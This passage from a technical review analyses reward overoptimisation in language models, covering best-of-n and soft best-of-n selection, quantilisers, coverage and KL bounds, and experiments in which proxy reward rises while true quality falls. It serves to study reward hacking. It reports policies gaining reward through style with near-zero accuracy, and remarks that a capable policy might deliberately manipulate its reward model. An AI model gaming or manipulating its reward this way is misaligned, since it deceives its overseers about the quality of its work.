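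They start from a simplified model. The possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ (τ in the previous section), and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. An annotator compares M pairs of answers. A policy may use these comparisons in any way, as long as its KL divergence from a reference policy that ignores the rewards is at most K. Its average gain in true reward then can't exceed

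σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K follows from the algebra behind the tilted policy. Measure rewards from their mean. For any β above zero, E_π[r] − KL(π‖π_ref)/β is at most (1/β) times the log of the average of e^(βr) under π_ref, and for normal rewards that log is at most β²σ²/2. So

gain ≤ K/β + βσ²/2.

This limit holds for every β and is tightest at β = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The tightest limit matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

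The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best a policy can do is to find the best of the roughly 2pM suitable answers in the data, and the largest of N normal rewards exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing an answer outside the data.)

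If p = 0.01 (an arbitrary value), the gain is at most 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit.

Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), optimising harder no longer raises the limit, so the bound predicts a plateau but gives no reason for a fall. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound, using the posterior mean as the proxy. Optimising a posterior mean harder can't reduce the expected true reward. True reward can fall only if the proxy is wrong in a more specific way.

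Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n.

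For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks (R² = 0.992). Lines in √M and M fitted much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. But a line in log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), with an R² of 0.990, and a significance test could not distinguish the two. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the peak grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

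The pattern held when label noise changed 33.6% of the preferences. It also held when Aouad and colleagues approximated the tilted policy by applying a softmax to all 8,192 answers. The peaks under this method followed the same formula, with an R² of 0.991 for the smallest proxies. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, R² ranged from 0.947 to 0.992.

The gold model again stands in for people, and tilting stands in for actual training, which may fall short of tilting. The fits describe only the height of the peak, not how far true reward falls after it. The gold scores were also not quite normally distributed. For all four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

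### Errors that cause a fall

Whether true reward falls depends on the answers at the very top of the proxy's ranking, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* Write Q(u) for the average true reward of answers at percentile u. The winner's percentile has density n·u^(n−1), so the expected true reward of best-of-n is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

If Q keeps rising up to the highest scores, true reward never falls as n grows. If Q rises and then falls, so that the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them, true reward peaks once, at some finite n, and then declines.

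A very small flaw in the proxy is enough to make true reward eventually fall as optimisation increases. Suppose a proxy ranks answers perfectly, except that the top 0.1% are worthless, with Q(u) = u up to u = 0.999 and zero above it.

| n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 0.36 |

Best-of-16 picks a worthless answer 1.6% of the time, compared with 64% for best-of-1,024. The flaw would barely change the score on a benchmark that averages over all answers.

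*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant can't make true reward decline, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

For random errors, what matters is how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct (r = 1) and half are wrong (r = 0), and the reward model adds an independent error to each. To score s, a correct answer needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong answer needs an error of s. The chance that an answer with that score is correct depends on how much more likely the smaller error is:

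| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 73% | 52% |

(The normal error has standard deviation 1, the Laplace error has scale 1 and the t distribution has 3 degrees of freedom.)

Large normal errors become rare so quickly that an answer with a very high score is almost certainly correct, and best-of-n keeps improving. Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each additional point, so beyond a score of 1 a higher score adds no information and true reward reaches a plateau. The t distribution has such heavy tails that an error of 50 is almost as likely as an error of 49, so an extreme score gives almost no information, and with enough candidates best-of-n does no better than a random pick. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when errors have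 very light tails and true rewards have no upper limit, the average true reward of answers above a score threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

In simulations, Gui and colleagues found that true reward had started to fall by n = 512 for t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at that point, though the theory predicts an eventual fall. A stronger correlation between score and true reward delayed the decline and made it smaller, but did not prevent it.

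A proxy that is noisier on bad answers can do more damage, even when its errors are normally distributed. Suppose half the answers are correct. Correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 1 has an 82% chance of being correct, but the chance falls to 47% at a score of 2 and 0.4% at a score of 3. With many candidates, the highest-scoring one is almost certainly wrong, so picking it is worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues simulated a failure of this kind with a proxy whose ranking accuracy was 83%.

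Other errors are systematic. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selection then favours answers so long that this is no longer true. Gao and colleagues suspect that failures outside the training distribution cause most of the decline in their experiments, and so account for b. Length can also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then wastes effort on longer answers that are no better, though not necessarily worse. A capable enough policy might also manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that their laws might not hold for stronger ones.

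### Tests on recent reward models

In recent tests of best-of-n, true reward declines in some settings but not in others. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 examples labelled by a simulated true reward. True reward sometimes fell as n grew, even when the labels contained no noise. The decline was more pronounced when they corrupted 25% of the labels, and more apparent with less training data. In some runs with large training sets, true reward fell from the first additional samples.

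Gui and colleagues found much less overoptimisation with existing reward models and answers that can be checked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four reward models scored them. When a reward model received both the question and the answer, accuracy never declined significantly as n increased. Accuracy clearly declined only when a reward model from the Tulu family scored MATH-500 answers without seeing the questions. It peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The decline was no longer significant when the researchers masked the question instead of leaving it out, which suggests that the unfamiliar input format mattered more than the missing information.

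They also examined a public collection of 32 answers per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction-following. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. These results are encouraging for best-of-n at ordinary budgets, but they can't rule out a decline at larger ones, because a flaw that affects one answer in a thousand would rarely appear among 32 answers.

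Training against a proxy still produces large failures. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of reinforcement learning and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested process reward models, which score the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion. One policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while its accuracy stayed near zero. About 43% of the reward gained through training disappeared when the wording was changed, so a good part of the gain came from style. Preference training shows the same pattern. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

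### Unit tests and other pass/fail checks

Many systems check answers instead of ranking them. A program either passes its unit tests or fails, and the system submits one that passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success on a given task when the system picks at random among the candidates that pass:

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^n),

where s is the chance that a single candidate passes and precision is the share of passing candidates that are correct. This never falls as n grows, but it can't rise above the precision. Suppose a model writes a correct program 20% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. The success rate is 56% with four candidates, 82% with sixteen, and never more than 83%.

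Choosing the highest score is limited instead by the precision among the very highest scores, which can be better or worse than the average precision of everything that passes. Iyengar compared the two approaches using a combined score from many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, picking the highest combined score gave 86–93% correct answers, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers with language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, picking the highest combined score gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single judge call. Asking more judges doesn't always help, because they make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

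Unit tests miss errors as well. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the original tests of two coding benchmarks and ran much more thorough tests on them. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often than those by stronger models. Some weak models therefore could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many programs they wrote.

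Iyengar reports an apparently opposite result. On one of the same benchmarks, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 12% of Vicuna's.

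Accuracy levels off in these experiments, but usefulness can fall if a wrong program does more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct submission a value of 1, a wrong one a penalty, and no submission a value of 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they didn't penalise computation. With a high enough penalty, the best limit is zero. At a penalty of 4, a passing program is worth submitting only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and a passing program is more often wrong on the hard tasks that remain.

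## The case for smoothing the choice

In best-of-n, n sets both how many answers the system considers and how strongly it favours high scores. Soft best-of-n controls the second separately, through β, so an engineer can draw a thousand answers and still set β low enough that a few misleading scores rarely determine which one is chosen.

The proxy from the previous section ranks answers perfectly except for the top 0.1%, which are worthless. Best-of-1,024 returns a worthless answer 64% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.36. A softmax over the same 1,024 candidates, with percentiles as scores and β = 20, returns a worthless answer about 2% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.93. Any β between 20 and 50 does about as well, so β doesn't need to be set exactly.

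### Convergence to the tilted policy

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* presents the method as a practical way to approximate the tilted policy π_β, which nobody can sample from directly. An engineer can also change β between questions without retraining.

The paper's main theorem limits how far soft best-of-n can be from its target. Write π_soft for the policy that results from n candidates, and C_β for the coverage of the tilted policy. Then

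KL(π_β‖π_soft) ≤ log(1 + (C_β − 1)/n).

To see why, let A be the average of e^(β r̂) over an answer y and n − 1 other draws. Soft best-of-n returns y with probability π_ref(y) · e^(β r̂(y)) · E[1/A]. The tilted policy has the same form, with the constant 1/Z in place of E[1/A]. Since 1/x is a convex function, E[1/A] is at least 1/E[A], and therefore

π_β(y)/π_soft(y) ≤ E[A]/Z = 1 + (e^(β r̂(y))/Z − 1)/n.

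The KL divergence is the average under π_β of the logarithm of the left-hand side. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The average of e^(β r̂(y))/Z under π_β is C_β, which gives the theorem.

If the scores are percentiles, C_β is close to β/2 for large β. At β = 10, the divergence is at most 0.22 with 16 candidates, 0.06 with 64 and 0.016 with 256. Keeping the divergence equally low with a sharper tilt requires proportionally more candidates. The paper also gives a simpler limit for any scores between 0 and 1, sinh²(β/2)/n, but it is far looser, at 21.5 for β = 10 and 256 candidates.

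The theorem shows that the divergence shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. It shrinks faster in the paper's own two-answer example, although the paper claims that no faster rate is possible in general. Suppose two equally likely answers score 0 and 1, and β = log 3, so that the tilted policy returns the better one 75% of the time. Soft best-of-n returns it 62.5% of the time with two candidates, 69.4% with four and 72.4% with eight. The gap roughly halves with each doubling of n. Since the KL divergence depends on the square of a small gap, it falls about fourfold, which makes soft best-of-n a better approximation than its proponents claim.

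Long answers can require far more candidates. The paper considers a text of m independent tokens whose reward is the average of m token rewards, each between 0 and 1. This average varies less as the text gets longer, so a gain of ε over the mean takes at least about e^(2mε²) candidates. For a gain of 0.1, this means at least about 7 candidates at 100 tokens and 22,000 at 500. Choosing token by token avoids this growth but requires a reward score at every step. Tokens in real text are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

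The theory uses a single reward and doesn't separate proxy from true reward, and the paper has no experiments on language models. The theory shows that soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy for whatever scores it receives. Whether that policy gives good answers depends on the errors in the scores.

### A limit on how much any answer can gain

The bound that Aminian and colleagues prove on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n contains a more direct argument for smoothing. For scores between 0 and 1, even an answer with the top score competes against n − 1 candidates whose softmax weights are at least e^(−β) times its own. So soft best-of-n makes no answer more than

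n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β))

times as likely as it was under π_ref. The KL bound is the logarithm of this factor.

| n | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 14.5 | 16 |
| 256 | 2.7 | 18.7 | 94.2 | 256 |
| 4,096 | 2.7 | 20.0 | 143.3 | 4,096 |

This factor is at most n for best-of-n and at most e^β for soft best-of-n, however many candidates the system draws. If a kind of bad answer makes up one in 10,000 of π_ref's answers, soft best-of-n at β = 3 returns it at most about 0.2% of the time, however high the proxy scores it. The quantiliser gives the same kind of protection, which doesn't require knowing which answers the proxy overrates.

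The limit also applies to good answers, so an excellent answer that π_ref produces once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 0.2% chance of being selected, even if the proxy always gives it the highest score.

### When true reward has a single peak

A designer who wants to avoid overoptimisation has to know how true reward depends on n. According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, the expected true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking), or decline from the start. If there is only one peak, a simple numerical search can find it.

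The theorem assumes that true reward is bounded and that a larger n consistently shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers. Best-of-n satisfies both conditions, but they are not enough. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and for those above the 99th, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then earns 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.99^n:

| n | Expected true reward |
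|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.63 |

True reward rises, falls and rises again. The published proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

The conclusion does hold if Q(u), the previous section's average true reward at percentile u, itself turns at most once. Integrating the formula for the expected true reward by parts and differentiating with respect to n gives its slope,

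∫₀¹ Q′(u) · |log u| · u^n du.

Suppose Q rises up to some percentile c and falls after it. Dividing the slope by c^n doesn't change its sign and replaces u^n with (u/c)^n. As n grows, (u/c)^n shrinks for u below c, where Q′ is positive, and grows for u above c, where Q′ is negative. The scaled slope therefore only decreases, so it changes sign at most once, from positive to negative. If Q falls and then rises, the same argument gives at most one minimum. In general, the true reward of best-of-n can't switch between rising and falling more often than Q does.

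The condition holds if the proxy is wrong only about the answers it scores highest, for example because it overrates extremely long ones. It may fail if the proxy has several separate flaws, and a search may then stop at the wrong peak.

The argument does not apply to soft best-of-n with n fixed and β varying, because it relies on the simple density of the winner's percentile, n·u^(n−1), and soft best-of-n has no comparably simple density. For each set of candidates, true reward follows its own curve as β rises, and the expected true reward is the average of these curves. Even if each curve peaks only once, the average can peak more than once when the peaks fall at different values of β. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails here and that standard numerical methods become unstable. With unlimited candidates, soft best-of-n becomes the tilted policy, whose density is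 proportional to e^(βu) for percentile scores. In that case, a single-peaked Q again leads to a single peak in expected true reward.

### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two parameters to set. Best-of-n has one, the number of candidates, but the first few increases change the KL divergence in large steps, from 0 with one candidate to 0.19 with two and 0.43 with three. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one continuous parameter, μ, and randomises the number of candidates instead of the final choice. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for random counts) with mean μ, adds one so that there is always a candidate, samples that many answers and returns the one with the highest score.

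The winner's percentile is below t if the guaranteed candidate falls below t, which has probability t, and all the extra ones do too, which has probability e^(−μ(1−t)). Multiplying the two and differentiating gives the density

(1 + μu) · e^(−μ(1−u)).

The factor e^(μu) in this density has the same form as the tilted policy's e^(βu). The tilted policy has the lowest possible KL divergence for any given average score. Khalaf and colleagues calculated numerically that Best-of-Poisson's divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the tilted policy's when both reach the same average percentile. An engineer can therefore approximate the ideal result of KL-penalised training at any penalty weight by changing μ, without training a new model for each weight.

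Best-of-n does almost as well by this measure. At the same average percentile, its divergence exceeds the tilted policy's by about 0.02 for two to four candidates and by 0.002 for sixteen. The main advantage of Best-of-Poisson is therefore fine control at small n.

Best-of-Poisson also needs percentile scores to closely match the tilted policy, because tilting by raw scores can produce a very different distribution. It always returns its highest-scoring candidate, so it avoids misleading scores only by drawing few candidates. In the experiments below, its true reward rose and fell much as it did for best-of-n.

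### Experiments with faulty proxies

Khalaf and colleagues first tested smoothing on a proxy reward with a deliberate flaw. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to generate 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and treated a reward model's scores for those summaries as the true reward. The proxy matched the true reward except among the top-scoring 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, where better summaries received lower proxy scores.

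As n increased, the true reward of best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson eventually fell. Soft best-of-n with the best β for each n avoided much of the loss. Even with only the top 5% reversed, it scored about 10% higher than best-of-n from around n = 50, measured by the probability that the chosen summary's true reward was at least 10% above that of a randomly selected one.

The experiment shows how much smoothing can gain in favourable conditions. The flaw was at the top of the ranking, where smoothing helps most, and the researchers knew the true reward when they chose β. Best-of-n is soft best-of-n with an infinite β, so the best β can never do worse than best-of-n. The experiment could therefore measure only the size of any advantage.

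The second experiment used the previous section's proxies with natural errors. These had only 44 million parameters, and some were trained on data with 25% of the labels corrupted. The researchers repeated each training run with four random seeds. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a test environment for learning from human feedback, and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had written 12,600 answers to each. AlpacaFarm's own reward model, trained on human preferences, provided the true reward. The researchers compared the selection methods on 800 prompts.

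In the runs where best-of-n peaked and then declined, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β reached the same peak and stayed nearly level as n increased further. Best-of-n needed fewer candidates to reach that peak. In the runs where true reward fell from the start, the best β was zero, which means picking at random. In a few runs, true reward fell or stayed flat at small and medium n, then suddenly rose at large n, so a designer who tested only small n would have stopped too early.

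A 44-million-parameter proxy is tiny by current standards. In a conference presentation of the work, Khalaf and colleagues reported that adjusting the strength of selection also reduced overoptimisation with 8-billion-parameter reward models on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They set the strength with HedgeTune, a procedure that uses a sample of answers with known true rewards.

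### What the regret bounds compare

Aminian and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for smoothing when the proxy contains errors. They study regret, the gap in expected true reward between a given rule and a policy that always returns the best possible answer. The true and proxy rewards are both percentiles, so regret is at most 1.

They measure the proxy's errors with a quantity they call the tilted error:

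ε_β = (1/β) · log E[e^(β(r − r̂)²)],

where the average is over answers from π_ref. As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean squared error. As β goes to infinity, it becomes the square of the single largest error, however rare that error is. Suppose the proxy is off by 1 on 5% of answers and exactly right on the rest. The tilted error is then 0.05 at β = 0, 0.08 at β = 1, 0.42 at β = 5 and 1 in the limit.

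Let p be the probability that π_ref writes one of the truly best answers, and p̂ the probability that it writes one with the highest possible proxy score. The regret of soft best-of-n is at most the sum of three terms:

- **Proxy error:** √ε_β · (1/√p̂ + 1/√p)
- **Limited candidates:** √(2 · log(1 + (1/p̂ − 1)/n))
- **Smoothing:** log(1/p)/β

The first term is the damage from errors in the scores, which is greater when π_ref rarely produces the best answers. The second accounts for having only n candidates instead of an unlimited number, and it vanishes as n grows. The third is the loss from sometimes passing over the best answer, and it falls as β rises.

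For best-of-n, β is infinite, so the third term disappears, but the first contains the largest error the proxy makes on any answer. Best-of-n has the smaller bound if the proxy makes no errors. If the proxy makes a few large errors, soft best-of-n can have the smaller bound at an intermediate β, because the tilted error then gives rare mistakes less weight.

Soft best-of-n can have a smaller upper bound on regret than best-of-n without having less regret. Aminian and colleagues illustrate their theorem with rewards of 0 or 1, 256 candidates, p = p̂ = 5% and a proxy that is wrong on 5% of answers. The bound for soft best-of-n is lowest at β = 1.9, where it is about 5.2, compared with 9.3 for best-of-n. Regret can't exceed 1, so neither bound is useful to a designer.

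In this example, 5% of answers are truly best, 5% have the top proxy score, and the two disagree on 5%, so half of the answers with the top proxy score are truly best. With 256 candidates, best-of-n almost always returns an answer with the top proxy score, so its expected true reward is 0.5 and its actual regret is 0.5. Soft best-of-n at β = 1.9 returns such an answer only about 26% of the time, so its expected true reward is about 0.15 and its actual regret is about 0.85. Soft best-of-n has the lower regret bound but does much worse here, because a high proxy score is the best available evidence of quality, even though it is wrong half the time.

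The bounds are even weaker for long text. If the best answer is one particular essay, p is tiny and 1/√p is huge, so any error makes the first term useless. The theorem still shows that a softer choice gives less weight to rare, large errors but loses more of the useful signal.

### A strong and a weak reward model

Aminian and colleagues also ran an experiment in which smoothing should help with one reward model but not with another. OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, wrote up to 256 answers to each question from AttaQ, a collection of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The proxies were ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model whose scores are fairly close to the true reward, and Beaver, a weaker 7-billion-parameter model. Aminian and colleagues converted both models' scores to percentiles among the 256 answers to each question. GPT-4o provided the true reward by rating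 how harmless each chosen answer was.

With ArmoRM, normalised harmlessness scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85, and smoothing gave no advantage over best-of-n. With Beaver, best-of-n got worse at large n, but suitable values of β reduced the decline. A third reward model, which has 13 billion parameters and is weaker than ArmoRM on this task, gave results similar to Beaver's.

This fits the theory, but the benefit was small. All scores with Beaver lay between about 0.48 and 0.52, including those for answers picked at random, so even the best setting beat a random pick by at most a few hundredths. Beaver was very little help to any selection rule. With the third model, the range was about 0.50 to 0.58. Someone with both ArmoRM and Beaver would gain far more by switching to ArmoRM than by smoothing the choice with Beaver.

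The ratings may also contain avoidable noise, because GPT-4o's instructions defined scores of 0, 1 and 2 but listed 1, 2 and 3 as the possible answers.

The useful values of β also varied widely between reward models. The researchers tried values from 2 to 128 with Beaver but only up to 1 with the third model, even though they had put both sets of scores on the same percentile scale. They found good values by comparing results under GPT-4o's ratings, which here represent the true reward. A system that has only the proxy can't make that comparison. Aminian and colleagues leave the choice of β to future work and suggest cross-validation or estimating the quantities in their bounds.

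## The case for penalising rare outputs more strongly

Softmax selection and KL penalties both weight answers by the exponential of their score. An answer that is very rare under π_ref can therefore become common if its score is high enough, even though the reward model was probably trained on few answers like it. Some researchers conclude that the penalty should be on coverage instead of the KL divergence. Coverage is the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under π_ref, averaged over the new policy's answers.

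### How coverage limits scoring errors

Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on π_ref's answers, so that ε² = E_{π_ref}[(r̂ − r)²]. A new policy π writes the same answers in different proportions, so its average error equals π_ref's average error with each answer weighted by π/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

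E_π|r̂ − r| = E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref) · |r̂ − r|] ≤ √C_π · ε.

Here C_π is the coverage of π, because averaging the ratio under π is the same as averaging its square under π_ref. If ε is 0.1, the scores overstate the true reward by at most 0.2 on average for a policy with a coverage of 4, and by at most 1 for a policy with a coverage of 100.

The proxy from earlier sections ranks answers perfectly except for its top 0.1%, which are worthless. Its ε is 0.032. For best-of-1,024, the limit on overstatement is 0.72 and the actual overstatement is 0.64. For best-of-16, the limit is 0.09 and the actual overstatement is only 0.02. The limit is closest to the actual overstatement when the largest errors fall on the answers whose probability has risen most, which is the case designers fear.

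No similar limit follows from the KL divergence. Suppose every answer has a true reward of 0, but one answer in a million scores 1 and the rest score 0. Then ε is 0.001. The tilted policy with β = 11.6 returns the overrated answer 10% of the time. Its KL divergence is 1.06, slightly less than that of best-of-7, but its coverage is about 10,000. On average, its scores overstate its true reward by 0.1, a hundred times ε. Best-of-7 returns the overrated answer at most seven times in a million.

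The factor of a hundred can grow without limit at the same KL divergence if the overrated answer becomes even rarer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence gives a weaker limit, ε + √(KL/2), but this doesn't shrink to zero as the proxy improves. A better limit based on KL needs stronger information about the errors, such as the tilted error in Aminian and colleagues' regret bounds, which gives large errors exponentially more weight.

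### Coverage on percentile scores

When scores are percentiles, each rule has a density g(u) over the percentile u, and its coverage is the integral of g². This gives

- n²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n,
- (β/2) · coth(β/2) for the tilted policy, where coth z = (e^z + e^(−z))/(e^z − e^(−z)),
- 1/q for the quantiliser, which draws at random from the top fraction q.

Each rule in the table is set to reach the same average percentile, 94.1%. The last row shows the policy with the lowest possible coverage for that average. Its density rises in a straight line from zero.

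| Rule | Setting | Coverage | Largest probability ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 16 | 8.3 | 16 | 1.84 |
| Tilted policy | β = 17 | 8.5 | 17 | 1.83 |
| Quantiliser | q = 11.8% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.14 |
| Lowest coverage | straight line | 7.6 | 11.3 | 1.93 |

The four coverages are nearly equal, so there is little reason to prefer one rule over another on percentile scores. Exponential weights are dangerous only when one answer scores far above the rest, and percentiles prevent that. The objection to exponential weights therefore applies only when they are used on raw scores, as in ordinary KL-penalised training.

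Best-of-n is safer than that training in one respect, because it never makes an answer more than n times as likely as it was under π_ref, whatever the scores. Its coverage is therefore at most n, and the scores of the answers it picks overstate their true reward by at most √n · ε on average.

### Quantilisers

The quantiliser caps the probability ratio directly, at 1/q. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The quantiliser ranks actions by expected utility, and its base distribution might be the actions a person would take. If people almost never take actions that would crash the market, the quantiliser rarely takes them either.

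If actions have hidden, non-negative costs, the cap means that choosing from the top 10% can multiply the expected cost by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely, the hidden cost could lie entirely on that action and the guarantee would fail. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore respect the cap, and expected utility is highest when the top-ranked actions get as much probability as the cap allows.

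A language model can approximate a quantiliser with q = 10% by writing 100 answers and returning one of the ten highest scorers at random. With the proxy whose top 0.1% of answers are worthless, this quantiliser has an average true reward of 0.94, which equals the best result of best-of-n at any n. Drawing more candidates does not make the quantiliser worse, because q stays fixed.

A quantiliser's protection depends on the base distribution. If a language model writes harmful answers 1% of the time and the proxy ranks them highest, a quantiliser with q = 1% writes only harmful answers. Taylor also showed that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The caps on how much more likely an output can become multiply over repeated choices. A system that picks each of ten paragraphs from the top 10% can make each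 choice ten times as likely, and so make a particular combination ten billion times as likely. This matters because harm may depend on the combination.

One objection to any system that settles for "good enough" is that building a maximiser is often a good enough way to reach its goal. MIRI replies that a quantiliser is unlikely to do this if handing a decision to a maximiser is rare under the base distribution.

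### When a tiny KL divergence allows an enormous score

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) shows that a KL penalty can fail badly when scores are heavy-tailed under π_ref, meaning that the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). If the average score is finite, then for any target score and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence.

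To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above it to some small value α. Scale all the other answers down slightly to make room. The average score rises by at least about α · t. The KL divergence is at most about

α · log(1/P(r̂ > t)).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/P(r̂ > t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t. So if α = c/t for any fixed c, however large, the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, while the score gain stays near or above c.

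The table applies this to scores that follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose average is zero. It uses α = t^(−0.8), which makes the average score keep rising:

| Threshold t | New chance of a score above t | Average score | KL divergence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 2.4 | 0.65 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 6.0 | 0.056 | 14,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 9 million |

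In the last row, the policy is almost identical to π_ref as measured by KL divergence, and 9,999 of its 10,000 answers are ordinary. If true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the limit σ√(2K) from Aouad and colleagues' analysis allows a gain in true reward of at most 0.07, so almost all of the gain in score is error.

A coverage penalty would be large enough to rule out the last two policies. But it too can fail if the tails are so heavy that ε is infinite, because the bound √C_π · ε is then infinite as well. The quantiliser's guarantee needs only a finite average cost.

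The theorem proves only that these policies exist, and training may not find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing during training, in which case true reward might grow too. It describes a worse outlook for training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can then raise its average score by making its rare overrated answers more extreme, and it may give up quality elsewhere to do so.

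A reward with an upper limit rules out the theorem's extreme case, but an artificial limit can introduce other errors. For example, if a trading system's reward stops rising beyond a certain profit and stops falling beyond a certain loss, it gives the system no incentive to seek larger profits or avoid larger losses.

### Independent errors with light tails

The same work has a more encouraging theorem for KL penalties. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, both terms have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

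This is because the tilted policy's weights e^(β r̂) split into e^(βr) times e^(β · error), and the second factor is independent of true reward. The distribution of true reward therefore changes exactly as if the policy had been tilted by r itself. The result also requires the sum Z to stay finite at every β. The paper's definition of light tails includes Laplace errors, but if their scale is 1, Z is infinite once β reaches 1, so no optimal policy exists.

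If the error depends on true reward, selecting for higher scores may not raise average true reward without limit, even when the errors average zero for every true reward. In the paper's counterexample, true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error. The paper states that the average true reward of answers above a threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because among the answers with errors, those with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to pass. The counterexample still holds, since this limit is also finite.

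### The tails of real reward models

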